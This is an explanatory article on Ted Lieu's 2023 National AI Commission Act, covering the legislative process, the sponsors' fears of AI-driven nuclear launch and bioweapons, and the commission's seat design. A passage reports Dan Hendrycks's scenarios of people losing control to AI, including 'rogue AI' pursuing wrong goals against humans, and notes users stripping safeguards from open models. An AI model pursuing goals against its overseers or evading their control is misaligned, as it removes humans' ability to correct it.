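# The 2023 House proposals for a federal AI agency and a National AI Commission

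## What was proposed in 2023, and who proposed it?

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives from California, called in a newspaper essay for a new federal agency to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In June he introduced the National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223), which would have set up a temporary panel of experts to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Lieu wanted the panel first because he did not think Congress would vote for an agency outright. Ken Buck, a Republican from Colorado, and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, introduced the bill with him. It never left the House committee that received it and expired in January 2025.

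Lieu (2023), in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, an essay for the New York Times, called for "a dedicated agency to regulate A.I." but gave it no name, budget or list of powers. He wanted a commission to recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should regulate and what standards should apply. The bill that followed, the U.S. Congress' *National AI Commission Act* (2023), was more cautious. The commission would recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed", so a new agency was only one possible recommendation.

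### Agencies and commissions

A regulatory agency is a standing government body that Congress empowers to make and enforce binding rules. Lieu's example was the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Congress passes a law that sets broad goals, and the agency writes the specific requirements to meet them. According to the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes these rules, an agency must give notice of a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them in the final version and state the rule's legal basis. Courts can review whether the agency has stayed within the power Congress gave it. Within those limits, the agency can write and later revise a rule without another vote in Congress.

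A study commission has no such power. Its members investigate a question, recommend what the government should do, and disband, but they cannot carry out the recommendations themselves. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, gives a working definition of a congressional commission: an independent body of several members that Congress establishes for a limited time in an advisory or commemorative role. Members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. Congress has created more than 170 of these commissions since 1989, a few of them only to plan anniversaries.

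Lieu's National AI Commission would have been a study commission, like the 9/11 Commission. Its 20 appointed members would have written three reports over about two years and then disbanded. The word "commission" in a name doesn't distinguish such bodies from regulators like the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court.

Under the bill, the commission's final report was to contain recommendations for a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework". The word "binding" refers to the rules that the government might later adopt. The report itself would have had no legal force, so no AI company would have had to change anything if Congress and the president had ignored it.

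### How a House bill moves, and how it lapses

Creating either body takes an act of Congress, and most bills come nowhere near becoming law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the process usually starts when a member submits a bill electronically or puts it in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. The bill typically gets the next available number. Lieu's was number 4223, less than six months into a two-year Congress, which gives some idea of how many bills it was competing with.

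The Speaker of the House then refers the bill to each committee with authority over its subject, on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. Most bills go to a single committee. H.R. 4223 went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day its sponsors introduced it.

A committee receives far more bills than it can deal with, and its chair, who always comes from the majority party, chooses which ones to take up. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify for and against the bill, but a bill can advance without one. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where committee members propose amendments and vote on them. If a majority then votes to "report" the bill, it becomes eligible for a vote of the whole House. A chair who dislikes a bill, or has no time for it, can stop it by taking no action.

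This happens to most House bills. For the two years of Lieu's bill, the official tallies in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and its successor, *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), add up to 10,556 bills introduced in the House and 831 reported by its committees, or about 8%. This share is only a rough guide, because a committee can also write its own bill and report that instead of one it received.

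If a bill gets out of committee, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether and when the House will consider it. They put most bills through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. The House sets the terms for other bills case by case, and those need only a simple majority. The Senate is slower because a simple majority there usually cannot force an end to debate, so a contested bill in practice needs 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must agree to identical text before the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

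Sponsors sometimes arrange for an ally to introduce a matching bill, called a companion bill, in the other chamber. This lets the House and Senate work on the same idea at the same time and shows that it has support in both. It does not remove any steps from the process, because both chambers must still pass the same bill.

All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. When the Congress ends, every unfinished bill lapses without a final vote or announcement, and a member who wants to try again has to introduce the proposal as a new bill. Lieu's bill was introduced in the 118th Congress, which ran from 3 January 2023 to 3 January 2025. The National Archives lists 274 public laws from that Congress, 34 from its first session and 240 from its second.

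### The sponsors

Lieu studied computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown, served on active duty as an Air Force lawyer, and spent nine years in the California legislature before he entered the House in 2015. By his own count, he was one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, and TIME also reported three out of 535. Selvin (2023), in *Congressman Ted Lieu*, a profile for a UCLA magazine, reported four members with a computer science "background", which may be a broader category.

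Lieu was also in the minority, since Republicans controlled the House throughout the 118th Congress. Although he was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, he had no power to schedule House business. He sat on the committee that received his bill, according to his office's *Calling for responsible use of AI*, but a Republican chaired it.

That made Buck, a Republican critic of large technology companies, a valuable sponsor of the bill. In *GOP Rep. Ken Buck warns Congress is 'behind' on AI*, a Fox News report from the week the bill was introduced, Elkind (2023) described him as a leader of Congress's response to "Big Tech" and quoted his complaint that Congress was moving "too slow" on AI. His stated reason for sponsoring the bill was more restrained. He wanted Congress to hear from experts before the government acted.

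Eshoo had standing on the subject as co-chair of the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, a forum where members exchange information but which cannot move bills. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023) that Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, "will be introducing" the companion bill in the Senate.

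Eight more House members eventually signed on. LegiScan's *US HB4223*, a bill-tracking page, lists ten cosponsors besides Lieu, and AIP's *National AI Commission Act*, a tracker run by the American Institute of Physics, shows that five were Republicans and five were Democrats. They ranged from Pramila Jayapal, on the left of the Democratic Party, to moderate Republicans such as Brian Fitzpatrick. Ten is a small number in a House of 435, but the party balance was deliberate and matched the bill's plan for each party to choose half of the commission's members.

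Supporters outside Congress were just as mixed, and they did not all want the same thing from the commission. In the endorsements that Lieu's office published with the bill, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called a centralized authority over advanced systems "a critical step". Public Citizen, a consumer group, welcomed recommendations on "a potential new agency". The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, did not mention an agency, but praised lawmakers for trying to understand AI before considering how to regulate it. All three could support a commission, partly because nobody yet knew what it would recommend.

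### AI rules in early 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, two months before Lieu's essay came out. Lieu had ChatGPT write the essay's opening paragraph. Three days after the essay was published, he introduced a House resolution, a formal statement without the force of law, that ChatGPT had written in full. *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023) includes the prompt he used, which told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI.

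No federal agency had the job of regulating AI as such. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), an overview written for Congress that August, found that the United States had "yet to enact legislation to broadly regulate AI". The AI laws Congress had passed dealt mostly with research and the government's own use of AI. The most extensive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a White House coordinating office and an advisory committee, and directed the science agencies' AI work. Others required departments to keep inventories of the AI they used or to train the staff who bought it. None gave federal officials authority over what private companies could build or sell.

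Harris counted 75 bills in the previous Congress that dealt substantially with AI, six of which became law. A search on 23 June 2023, three days after Lieu and his colleagues introduced their bill, found 94 AI bills in the new Congress, none of which had passed.

Lieu called this "virtually zero regulation". That is a fair description of the rules written for AI, but it leaves out the general laws that applied whether or not a product contained AI. Many people preferred to build on those laws through sectoral regulation, which leaves AI to the existing regulator of each field, such as medicine, aviation or finance. The White House budget office had asked agencies in November 2020 to set out what authority they had over AI, but according to Harris, few had published a full answer. So in early 2023 it was hard to say how much the existing regulators could do. ChatGPT made the question harder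 because the model behind it was general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and so does not fit neatly within any one regulator's field.

The European Union's draft Artificial Intelligence Act set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, from no restrictions on the least risky to a ban on the most dangerous. Lieu's bill borrowed the idea of this risk-based framework and would have required the commission to sort AI applications by risk in much the same way.

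The nearest American equivalent was the AI Risk Management Framework, a guidance document for organizations that design or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department, released it on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered the framework, and NIST had spent 18 months working on it with companies and other agencies. NIST offered it "for voluntary use", and companies faced no penalty for ignoring it. Three days before the release, Lieu had praised the second draft but made the same complaint, that it was voluntary and carried no penalty. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, both took part in the release. Lieu's bill went to their committee five months later.

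The law on AI hardly changed while the bill was pending. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, as of June 2025, Congress had passed no law giving anyone broad authority over AI. In the meantime, groups of members of Congress had produced advice.

### Timeline

- **3 January 2023:** The 118th Congress opens, with Republicans in control of the House.
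- **23 January 2023:** Lieu calls for an AI agency in the New York Times and promises a bill for a commission to design it.
- **26 January 2023:** NIST releases its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.
- **26 January 2023:** Lieu introduces the House resolution that ChatGPT wrote.
- **April 2023:** Lieu introduces a separate bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control.
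- **20 June 2023:** Lieu, Buck and Eshoo introduce H.R. 4223, which goes to the Science Committee the same day.
- **February 2024:** House leaders announce a 24-member bipartisan task force on AI.
- **May 2024:** A bipartisan group of senators publishes a "roadmap" for AI policy after nine forums with outside experts.
- **December 2024:** The House task force publishes its report, with 89 recommendations.
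- **3 January 2025:** The House adjourns for the last time in the 118th Congress at 11:57 a.m., according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), and H.R. 4223 lapses.

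## What frightened the sponsors, and what did Lieu conclude?

Most of the harms in Lieu's January essay were ones he thought AI had already caused, such as a car crash, faked videos and facial recognition software that misidentifies people. ChatGPT wrote the opening paragraph, which is the most frightening part, after Lieu asked it for an "attention grabbing" start to an essay on why the government should regulate AI. It described a world where autonomous weapons "roam the streets", biased systems make decisions about people's lives and hackers launch devastating cyberattacks.

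Lieu told readers this in his second paragraph. He added that ChatGPT had surprised him with a compelling argument that reflected his own views, so its paragraph is some evidence of what he thought. But the part he wrote himself does not mention the weapons or the cyberattacks. Some journalists reported them anyway. *Congressman Calls For Federal AI Regulation To Protect Us*, an article on the computer hardware site HotHardware, had a headline about a "Skynet Doomsday", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and quoted the lines about autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. A news story that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023) reposted the next day led with self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, which are closer to what worried him in January.

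### The harms in the essay

Lieu wrote that AI "enthralled" him because it catches credit card fraud, predicts the weather and helps doctors detect disease early. He was freaked out by AI "left unchecked and unregulated", a narrower fear than the essay's title suggests.

He began with harms he called "merely disruptive". Teachers and newspaper editors would struggle to tell whether a person or a machine had written something, and deepfakes, computer-made videos and photographs of things that never happened, could pass for real.

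Lieu said other harms "could be deadly" and gave the example of a crash in a San Francisco tunnel on Thanksgiving Day in 2022, when a Tesla stopped suddenly and caused a pile-up that injured nine people. He didn't report any deaths. The car's "full self-driving" feature had apparently malfunctioned, though Lieu noted that investigators had not fully established the cause. He also said, in a single sentence, that social media algorithms had helped radicalize foreign terrorists and domestic white supremacists, but he cited no case or study.

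Lieu gave the most space to facial recognition. His first complaint was that the systems police use are less accurate for people with darker skin, so officers may suspect innocent people from minority groups. His second was about surveillance. Madison Square Garden Entertainment had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it, and the harm there came from software that worked. Better accuracy would help with the first problem but not the second, which it might well make worse, since governments and companies could then track people more reliably.

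Lieu's interviews from the same period are similar. In Lemonada Media's *Andy Talks to ChatGPT, a Congressman, and an Expert about AI*, a podcast recorded shortly after the essay came out, he talked mostly about jobs, deepfakes and bias. He expected AI to replace many programmers and said he would think twice about becoming a radiologist. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently shown him the next version of ChatGPT, and Lieu worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a post came from a voter in Kentucky or from the Kremlin. The host mentioned "killing robots" in a list of possible topics but steered the conversation to democracy, so Lieu's silence on them there is weak evidence of his views.

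Voice cloning was another concern. In The New Republic's *There's a Lot We Don't Know*, Lieu said an algorithm could imitate a person's voice with half an hour of recordings and sound exactly like them with six hours. He was fairly relaxed about this and thought people could learn to look out for fakes if warned.

### Why Lieu wanted an agency

Lieu based his case for an agency on his own experience. In 2022 he had introduced a bill to regulate how police use facial recognition. He and his staff had spent more than two years working on it with privacy and technology experts, and he expected that finding enough votes would take longer still. Because all that work covered only one use of AI, he concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a separate law for each use.

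He preferred an agency because it would be "nimbler" than the legislative process, have experts on its staff, and be able to reverse its own mistakes. In Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the transcript of a webinar that September, he said that regulators think about their subject every day, while members of Congress were busy trying to prevent a government shutdown. He added that if Congress makes a mistake in a law, only another act of Congress can fix it.

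The facial recognition bill is one case, and probably a hard one, because it dealt with police powers and civil liberties as well as technology. Other AI bills can be short. Lieu's bill on nuclear weapons, which he introduced three months after the essay, had one operative section. Congress didn't pass that either, which supports his point that lawmakers cannot keep up with AI one bill at a time.

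His claim about speed also needs some qualification. Binding rules bring public comments and court challenges, so an agency is quick only compared with Congress.

A larger gap in the argument is that all three reasons favor regulators over individual laws, but none favors a new AI agency over existing regulators. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, also has experts and can revise its rules. Renée DiResta, a Stanford researcher who appeared on the podcast with Lieu, asked how far Congress could empower existing agencies. The economist Anton Korinek, who moderated the Brookings webinar, had long supported a dedicated agency, but he asked Lieu why the government should add another regulator when it already had regulators for biotechnology and self-driving cars.

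In January, Lieu had written that the country needed a dedicated AI agency, but by September he was less sure and wanted experts to advise on the question. He defended regulators in general, but said he was "agnostic" about whether Congress should create one overarching agency or give perhaps eight existing ones more power over AI in their own fields.

### The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration

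Lieu cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent for an AI agency. He wrote that the way molecules interact with millions of different human bodies is complicated and not well understood, yet Congress created an agency to regulate drugs. By that reasoning, an incomplete understanding of AI is no reason to leave it unregulated.

The comparison answers that one objection. The FDA can ask a manufacturer to test a drug on people and show that it is safe and effective enough for a stated purpose, even without a complete theory of how the drug acts in the body. An AI regulator could likewise demand test results from a company without knowing exactly how the company's system produces answers.

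It works less well as a design for an agency. A drug is a definite product, and its maker applies to sell it for particular conditions. AI is a technique that companies build into cars, hiring software and toasters, and the model behind ChatGPT has no single purpose to test it against. Lieu saw part of this problem, writing that the government might leave the AI in a smart toaster alone but should regulate it in a car that can go over 100 miles per hour. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the product does, and cars already had a federal safety regulator. MeriTalk's *Rep. Lieu* reported that in September he told another audience he didn't know how members of Congress would even define AI if someone asked them to regulate it the following week.

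The FDA's main power is to keep a drug off the market until the company has shown that it is safe and effective. Lieu did not say whether his agency would have a similar power over AI systems. Without it, the agency would be more like a consumer protection office that acts after something has gone wrong. That might be enough for a biased hiring program, since the company can change the program and compensate people, but it would be of little use if a system had helped someone start a pandemic. Lieu's third reason for an agency was that it could correct its errors, but withdrawing a bad rule would not undo the deaths that the rule had failed to prevent.

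### The resolution that ChatGPT wrote

The House resolution that ChatGPT wrote for Lieu, which his office published in full, is bland. It opens with AI's potential to raise productivity and improve health care, and says the technology is advancing rapidly. It then declares that Congress has a responsibility to make AI safe and ethical, protect Americans' rights and privacy, spread the benefits widely and minimize "the risks". It does not name any risks or mention an agency or a commission.

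The resolution is therefore poor evidence of what Lieu feared, and he intended it mainly as a demonstration. He said in Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023) that it looked like any other resolution and that he wanted Congress to better understand what AI could do, for good and for bad. He told TIME that he had not needed to edit it. Its blandness may have helped make his point, since a chatbot had produced something that could pass for a congressional office's ordinary work.

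Lieu also said in the Spectrum News interview that AI was at the stage of a horse-drawn wagon but would become "a jet airplane with a personality" in a few years. He used versions of this line all year. It conveys how fast he expected AI to improve, and perhaps some unease about machines that act like people, but he didn't say what the more advanced AI might do.

### The nuclear launch bill

The first clear evidence of concern about catastrophe came in April. Lieu, Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat then studying for a master's degree in machine learning, joined Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts to announce a bill that would stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, dated the bill's introduction to 26 April 2023. In his profile interview with Selvin, Lieu treated the issue as urgent enough for Congress to act without waiting for a commission.

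The bill was an ordinary spending restriction. Markey's version, the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that was not subject to "meaningful human control." It used the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Human control was meaningful only if people controlled both the choice of targets and the time, location and manner of use.

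The Defense Department had already promised, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and the drafters quoted that promise. Buck did not think a policy was enough. "Some future administration could change a policy," he said in The Journal's *Colorado's Ken Buck wants to keep AI tech away from nation's nuclear*, whereas changing a law would require going back to Congress.

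Lieu liked agencies because they could change their rules without an act of Congress, whereas Buck wanted a law on nuclear weapons because only an act of Congress could change it. The two positions are consistent if the right rule is obvious for nuclear launch and unclear for most other uses of AI. Flexibility helps when lawmakers expect to get things wrong, but they may prefer a rule that is hard to change when they are sure of the answer and a mistake could kill millions.

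The bill dealt with the catastrophic risk that people might decide to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Its drafters wrote that a large-scale nuclear war would kill millions of people and cause firestorms, crop failure and catastrophic effects on the climate. Buck came closest of the sponsors to talking about an AI takeover when he mentioned films in which AI "takes over and fights wars". But his stated aims for the bill were more modest. He wanted to prevent accidents and to have responsible people, "probably more than one" of them, make the decision. In a statement for the bill, Lieu spoke of protecting future generations from "potentially devastating consequences".

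Markey later offered an amendment based on the bill, according to Fox News. The bill did not advance, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

### AI that can destroy the world

By June, Lieu had a standard way of explaining which AI Congress should worry about, and he repeated it in speeches and interviews through September. He used it at a Georgetown Law event two days after he introduced the commission bill, according to *Rep. Lieu On AI* (2023), a hostile write-up on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters. He compared most AI to a large ocean that lawmakers could ignore, and gave the example of a smart toaster with a preference for one kind of bread. He said a small lake of AI deserved attention, and divided it into three "buckets": AI that can destroy the world,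 AI that can kill an individual, and AI that harms society without killing anyone.

Lieu's second and third buckets covered the harms from his essay. The second held cars, trains and planes, which could kill people when their software failed, and he wanted regulators who knew more about AI. The third, which he called the hardest to deal with, held biased facial recognition, lending and hiring programs.

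The first bucket was a real change from January. On 27 July Lieu told the House that AI "can also destroy the world" and asked the Speaker to allow a vote on the nuclear bill, in a floor speech that he began by praising the economy (*Bidenomics*, 2023). He used nuclear launch as his example again in August, when he spoke to the Rotary Club of Beverly Hills, according to the Beverly Hills Courier's *Rep. Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech* (2023). At Brookings in September he added a second danger, that a chatbot could help terrorists make a virus and start a pandemic. He considered biological weapons much easier to make than nuclear ones, which require enriched uranium, and said he was working on legislation.

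His evidence was an experiment by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Lieu told it, Esvelt asked students to use AI chatbots to find out whether they could design a harmful virus, and within about an hour they had come up with a way to do it. Lieu found this "quite frightening". The danger he had in mind was that AI would make it easier for someone who wants to kill many people to do so. Turning the students' plan into a working virus would still take laboratory skill and materials, and Lieu did not say in his brief account how much of their information they could have found with an ordinary search.

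In Beverly Hills, Lieu called AI "a tool" and said it was neither a person nor sentient. The dangers he described in 2023 were people misusing AI, products failing, and a government giving machines powers that should have stayed with the government. He didn't argue that people might lose control of AI, though someone who sees it as a tool can still worry about that, because a tool that nobody can switch off can do a great deal of damage.

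### Eshoo, pathogens and open models

Eshoo warned about biological weapons nearly a year before Lieu did at Brookings. On 18 October 2022 she wrote to the president's national security adviser and the White House science office about "dual-use" AI, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. DataGuidance, a service that tracks privacy and technology law, reported that she urged officials to guard against potential harm from AI in biology as they would against harm from physical materials such as molecules.

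In July 2023, a month after the commission bill, she and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on the subject. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) shows that it went to a health subcommittee three days later. Ed Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Senate version, according to Markey's office in *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023).

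The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, reproduced in AGORA, would have ordered a senior health official to assess whether anyone could use AI, intentionally or unintentionally, to develop new pathogens or chemical weapons. That work could include monitoring "global biological catastrophic risks", which the drafters defined as risks of "sudden, extraordinary loss of life" and lasting damage to governments, economies or societies. This is the most explicit language about catastrophe in any of the sponsors' 2023 AI bills. The bill would have required a study of the danger but put no limits on AI developers.

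The drafters singled out open-source models, which Eshoo had been worrying about since the previous summer. Anyone can download an open-source or openly released model and run it on their own computer. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to take the model back. Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, this way in August 2022. A month later, Eshoo expressed "grave concerns" to the same two White House offices in a letter that Vote Smart has archived.

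The harms in that letter were ugly but not catastrophic. Users had made pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people, and Eshoo thought some had probably made sexual images of children. She also expected propaganda and disinformation. Her proposed remedy was severe by comparison. She asked officials to consider export controls, which the government uses to restrict sensitive technology. She also compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can produce either energy or "horrible atrocities", to show that both have good and bad uses, without claiming that an image generator was as dangerous as a bomb.

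Advocates of open technology objected to the letter. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), from the Foundation for American Innovation, came out less than three weeks later and took the view its title suggests. At the Brookings webinar, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected more broadly that proposals to license AI models, track chips and restrict open-source software threatened an "all-out war on computation". He considered government control of computing a real danger and extinction by AI a very hypothetical one.

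Lieu was less certain than either of them. He told Brookings that OpenAI could repair ChatGPT's safeguards whenever someone found a way around them, but that users could much more easily remove the safeguards from Llama 2, Meta's openly released model. He had asked the energy secretary, whose department works on nuclear proliferation, whether the government should allow such releases, and he was "still open to what the answer is". Korinek made a milder proposal, that companies should have to register their most advanced models with the government. Lieu doubted that this would reveal much, because so few companies could afford to build such models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the panel, disagreed. She pointed out that companies had stopped disclosing basic facts about their largest models, and argued that the government could not regulate those models without such information.

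### Did Lieu sign the extinction statement?

Lieu signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it in May 2023. "Ted Lieu, Congressman" appears near the top of the list of signatories, among AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, it verified signatories by email or personal contact. Korinek also said at Brookings that he and Lieu had both signed, and Lieu did not correct him.

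Lieu signed the statement four months after the essay and a few weeks before the commission bill. His signature is the best evidence that his fears extended to human extinction. However, the statement is very short, and people could sign it with quite different dangers in mind.

When Korinek asked Lieu how he described the risks to his constituents, Lieu said that the statement identified two, nuclear weapons and pandemics. He then talked about AI launching missiles and chatbots helping people to design viruses. This is an odd reading, because the Center had named pandemics and nuclear war for comparison, as other risks on a similar scale, and did not specify how AI might cause extinction.

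Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had organized the statement, and he spoke on the panel after Lieu had gone back to vote. Hendrycks agreed about biological weapons but also described two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, which is gradual, a company lets AI draft emails, then replaces some workers with AI assistants, then relies on AI for decisions because its competitors do and firms that hold back lose business. Eventually events move too fast for people to follow, and they keep only "nominal influence" over what the systems do, though nobody chose that outcome. In the second, which he called rogue AI, a system more capable than people acquires the wrong goals and pursues them against us. He thought deliberate misuse and competitive pressure deserved more attention than rogue AI over the next few years.

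Lieu's own examples included neither of these. He may have had them in mind when he signed, since he was well informed and the organizers' views were public, but the examples he gave to explain himself were of misuse and reckless delegation to machines. He addressed the control of AI more directly in 2026, when he told The Hill (*Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026) that he was "still freaked out by AI" and introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

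### Where "catastrophic concern" goes too far

The table below sorts the sponsors' concerns by severity. "Misuse" covers smaller-scale deliberate harm, and the last row includes any harm that could kill very large numbers of people, whether or not anyone intends it.

| | Lieu | Buck | Eshoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary harms** | Car crashes, biased facial recognition and hiring software, surveillance, lost jobs | A few large companies dominating AI and stifling competition | A general call for "guardrails" |
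| **Misuse** | Deepfakes, voice cloning, political disinformation | An unspecified risk to national security | Faked pornography, violent images, disinformation |
| **Catastrophe** | AI launching nuclear weapons, AI-assisted pandemics, signed the extinction statement | AI launching nuclear weapons | AI-assisted biological weapons |

Lieu's January essay did not warn of catastrophe. He did not mention extinction, loss of control, pandemics or nuclear weapons. The worst outcomes in the essay, including ChatGPT's paragraph, are armed robots in the streets and large cyberattacks, and the worst event Lieu described himself is a crash that hurt nine people.

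The label also fits Buck poorly, apart from his work on nuclear launch. He largely feared that Congress would neglect AI as it had neglected Big Tech. When he helped introduce the commission bill, he said only that it was "possible" that AI posed a great risk to national security, and he did not explain the risk. He was more specific about markets. In The Journal, he complained that the government had let two or three technology giants grow rich and stifle innovation, and he wanted AI companies to face competition. He told Fox News that Congress could have avoided some of the internet's later problems if it had learned from the first five or six years.

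The other sponsors were equally mild on the day they introduced the bill. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu warned of "significant harm", Eshoo mentioned guardrails and Schatz referred to "real risks". The only comparison with nuclear weapons and pandemics came from the Future of Life Institute, one of the outside groups that endorsed the bill. The sponsors chose to make a mild public case for the commission, but that doesn't prove they were calm in private, because sponsors who want votes from both parties have good reason to avoid talk of extinction.

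By the middle of 2023, Lieu had what could fairly be called catastrophic concerns about AI, as did Eshoo about biological weapons. Both feared mass death through human malice or bad decisions. The three sponsors did not propose a commission out of fear that AI would escape human control. They described two catastrophes in detail, nuclear launch and AI-assisted pathogens, and a separate bill on each followed within the year, without waiting for a commission's advice. The commission was meant for the much larger set of problems where they did not yet know what the rule should be.

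## What exactly would the commission have done?

The National AI Commission would have spent about two years reviewing how the federal government dealt with AI and recommending how to regulate it. The bill is a few pages long, and nearly all of it covers who would sit on the commission, what they would study and when they would report. It sets no rules for AI companies and does not define artificial intelligence.

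The bill opens with a nonbinding statement of opinion, called a "sense of Congress", that lawmakers could keep passing AI laws while waiting for the commission's reports. The sponsors' separate bills on nuclear launch and biological weapons therefore did not conflict with this one.

### How the 20 seats add up

The most senior Democrat and the most senior Republican in each chamber would each have appointed three of the commission's members, for a total of 12. The president would have appointed the other eight, but could have freely chosen only four of them. The House and Senate leaders of the opposing party would each have given the president a list of five people, and the president would have picked two from each list to fill the remaining four seats.

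Under President Biden, the opposing party was the Republicans, so the seats divide like this:

| Who chooses | Democratic seats | Republican seats |
|---|---|---|
| House party leaders | 3 | 3 |
| Senate party leaders | 3 | 3 |
| President Biden, free choice | 4 | 0 |
| President Biden, from the Republican lists | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** |

Under a Republican president the total would have been the same, with the four free choices on the Republican side. Control of Congress would not have mattered either, because the seats belonged to the two parties' leaders rather than to the Speaker or the Senate majority leader.

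Biden could have passed over three people on each list, so Republicans would not have fully controlled who filled their ten seats. A "Republican seat" means one whose member Republicans would have proposed, since the bill did not require anyone to belong to a party.

An even split like this is uncommon. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022), a Congressional Research Service guide, examined 168 commissions that Congress had set up since 1989 and found that only a few had one. Most balance the parties by dividing appointments between majority and minority leaders. Equal numbers can make a report more credible to both parties, but they can also leave neither side with enough votes to act.

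H.R. 4223 set no voting threshold, and according to Straus, commissions without one generally decide by simple majority. With 20 members, that means 11 votes, so ten Democratic appointees could have adopted a report with the support of one Republican appointee. The bill would have allowed this, though few Republicans in Congress would have considered the report bipartisan. The two co-chairs, one from each party's appointees, might have discouraged such a vote.

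The rule on vacancies could also have upset the balance between the parties. Members would have served until the commission closed, and if one left, the replacement would have been chosen "in the same manner as the original appointment". If one of Biden's four free choices had resigned after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the rule, read literally, would have let Trump choose the successor. Choosing a Republican would have given the party 11 seats to the Democrats' nine. Another clause calls for ten members from each party, and the bill does not specify which clause would prevail.

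### Who could have served

Every member needed a "demonstrated background" in at least one of four areas:

- computer science or the technical side of AI
- civil society, including constitutional law, civil liberties, ethics and the creative community
- industry and workforce
- government, including national security

No one background could account for a majority of the 20 members, so each was limited to ten. The bill set no minimum for any background. A commission with no computer scientists or civil liberties lawyers, made up of ten business executives and ten former defense officials, would have met the requirement.

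The limit would also have been hard to apply. A computer scientist who had worked for a chip company and then the Pentagon has three of the four backgrounds, and the bill does not explain whether that person counts once or three times. The five people making appointments would have chosen separately. If each of the four congressional leaders had picked three people from industry, the commission would have had 12 of them, which is over the limit. Nobody had the job of checking the total or deciding who should step aside.

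Lieu left the qualifications broad on purpose. *The National AI Commission Act* (2023), an analysis of the bill by the law firm Mintz, quotes the explanation he gave at the Georgetown event that June. He wanted to give the president and party leaders "wide discretion" and hoped they would find the right balance, adding that there was "a level of trust there". Straus describes the usual trade-off, which is that precise qualifications can shut out useful people but vague ones are hard to enforce. The qualifications in H.R. 4223 were on the vague side, and the bill let a leader appoint the head of an AI company to help design the rules for that company. The ten-seat limit was the only check on the industry's influence.

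### What the members would have studied

The bill first sets a general aim for the commission, which was to use its review and recommendations to "ensure" that "through regulation" the United States was reducing the harms of AI, protecting its lead in AI innovation and helping to set long-term guardrails that reflect American values. "Ensure" is a strong word for a body that could only give advice. "Through regulation" matters more, because it presupposes regulation. A commission that concluded the government should leave AI alone would have had trouble reconciling that conclusion with its instructions.

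The commission's first specific task was to review how responsibility for AI was distributed across federal agencies, whether those agencies had the capacity to handle it, and whether their approaches were consistent. Few agencies had fully answered the White House's 2020 request for this kind of information.

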